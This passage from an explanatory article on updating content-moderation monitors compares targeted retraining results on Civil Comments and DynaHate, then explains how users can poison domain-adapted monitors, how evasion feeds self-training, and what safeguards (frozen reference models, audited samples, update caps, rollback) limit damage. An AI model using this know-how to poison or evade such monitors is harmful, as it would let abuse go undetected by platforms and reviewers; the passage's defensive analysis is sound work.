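- 120 comments about which the model was most uncertain

DynaHate lacks the identity labels, so other high-ranking comments filled those 200 places. The researchers compared this "hard mix" with 800 random comments, balanced between toxic and harmless. Training changes only a small set of added weights and the final classification layer. The false positive rates below aren't in the paper, but they can be calculated from its accuracy, recall and share of toxic comments.

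| Test data | Update | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | None | 84.5% | 21.5% | 81.5% |
| Civil Comments | Random | 85.0% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| Civil Comments | Hard mix | 87.8% | 21.1% | 83.3% |
| DynaHate | None | 71.1% | 63% | 55.7% |
| DynaHate | Random | 81.7% | 70% | 58.6% |
| DynaHate | Hard mix | 85.2% | 71% | 60.1% |

The hard mix brought a modest but real improvement on Civil Comments, catching more toxic comments without flagging more harmless ones. The gain on DynaHate was larger but less impressive, because the updated model also flagged 71% of harmless comments. About 55% of the test comments were toxic, so flagging every comment would have been 55% accurate.

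Much of the DynaHate gain may come from a lower threshold. The researchers set each updated model's threshold on labelled target data, aiming for 85% recall, while the original model kept its old threshold. They didn't test the original model with a new threshold, which would have shown how much the extra training added.

The update would also require a lot of labelling where harm is rare. It needs 480 toxic comments, and at a 2% base rate a company would have to label about 24,000 random comments to find that many. Labelling only flagged comments would take less work, but it would mostly miss the low-scoring toxic ones that the update is designed to include.

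### When users supply the alignment data

So far we have assumed that nobody is trying to mislead the monitor. But DANN aligns its features with the unlabelled traffic it receives, and a group that sends 10% of that traffic supplies 10% of the target distribution. A company that adapts its monitor to live traffic therefore gives users some control over its features.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, prove a lower bound that helps explain the danger. As before, f_S and f_T are the probabilities that an item with given features is harmful in the source and in the target. Then

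error_T ≥ max(E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|) − error_S − 2·TV

A classifier with low source error must nearly match f_S on the source. If the features are aligned, it must also nearly match f_S on the target, so it is wrong wherever f_T differs from f_S.

Unlike the bound from counting flags, this one can be above zero even when base rates are equal. Suppose 2% of messages are harmful in both domains, but alignment has placed the target's harmful messages where the source has only harmless ones, and some of the target's harmless messages where the source has harmful ones. The labelling functions then disagree on 4% of messages. With perfect alignment and no source error, the target error is at least 4%. The monitor misses all the harmful messages and wrongly flags another 2% of traffic. Its flag rate is still correct, so checking that rate would not reveal the errors.

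We can't tell from the bound how likely this is. But the example by Zhao and colleagues showed that good and bad features can satisfy the training objective equally well, and Mehra and colleagues point out that a small amount of misleading data may then determine which kind the model learns.

In their experiments, they added misleading examples equal to 10% of the target dataset and trained four adaptation methods on four transfers between digit datasets. The most damaging kind of example reduced target accuracy from 67–96% to 0.3–12%. A second kind was also highly damaging on many of these transfers, while a third lowered accuracy by about 10 points at most.

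Networks pretrained on a large image collection held up better but could still lose most of their accuracy. In one transfer between sets of office photographs, DANN's accuracy fell from 65% to 18%. The accuracy of the class-weighted version by Tachet des Combes and colleagues fell from 68% to 16%, so correcting for base rates gave no protection there.

The misleading examples went into the labelled source data, so the experiments don't show that someone who can only send unlabelled messages could do as much damage. The experiments are most relevant to companies that take training labels from user reports or from the monitor's own decisions, since both let users influence the labels. Gong and colleagues warn that adapting on unlabelled test data exposes a model to attack, but don't measure the risk.

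Poisoning changes the classifier for everyone, and the damage remains after the attacker has left. In evasion, someone rewords a message until a fixed classifier misses it, and the scores of other people's messages don't change. A frozen monitor is safe from poisoning by live traffic but still vulnerable to evasion. With self-training, evasion can also poison the classifier, because abuse that the monitor misses can enter the next training set labeled "harmless".

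### Safeguards for a monitor that updates

A company that updates its monitor should keep a frozen reference model running alongside it. For probes, this takes little extra compute, since both versions can read the same activations. The reference may be wrong when the two disagree, especially if abuse has changed, but reviewers can use the disagreements to decide which messages to check. If the two versions classify 500 of 100,000 messages differently, labelling those 500 is enough to work out exactly how many more errors one makes than the other on that traffic.

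This comparison can't reveal harm that both versions miss. To find such harm, the company needs people to label random samples of all traffic, including unflagged messages. It should keep some of these labeled messages out of training and test each update on them. Users can't easily influence which messages are sampled, although a group that floods the platform will make up more of the sample.

Limits on each update reduce the damage one bad batch can do. The company can restrict which weights may change, cap the number of training messages from any one account, and hold back an update that changes the flag rate sharply. It should measure the total change from the frozen reference as well as the change from the previous version. Otherwise, a limit of 0.2 percentage points a week would let the flag rate move by more than 10 points in a year.

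If an update fails, the company needs to be able to restore an earlier version quickly. SAR automatically returns to the original weights when average entropy becomes abnormally low, which happened only three times in Niu and colleagues' experiments. Low entropy is a poor trigger for a monitor, because a good classifier should be confident about traffic that is nearly all harmless. A drop in recall or precision on the audited samples is a better reason to roll back. The company should also remove any training labels that the failed version produced, or the next version may learn the same mistakes.
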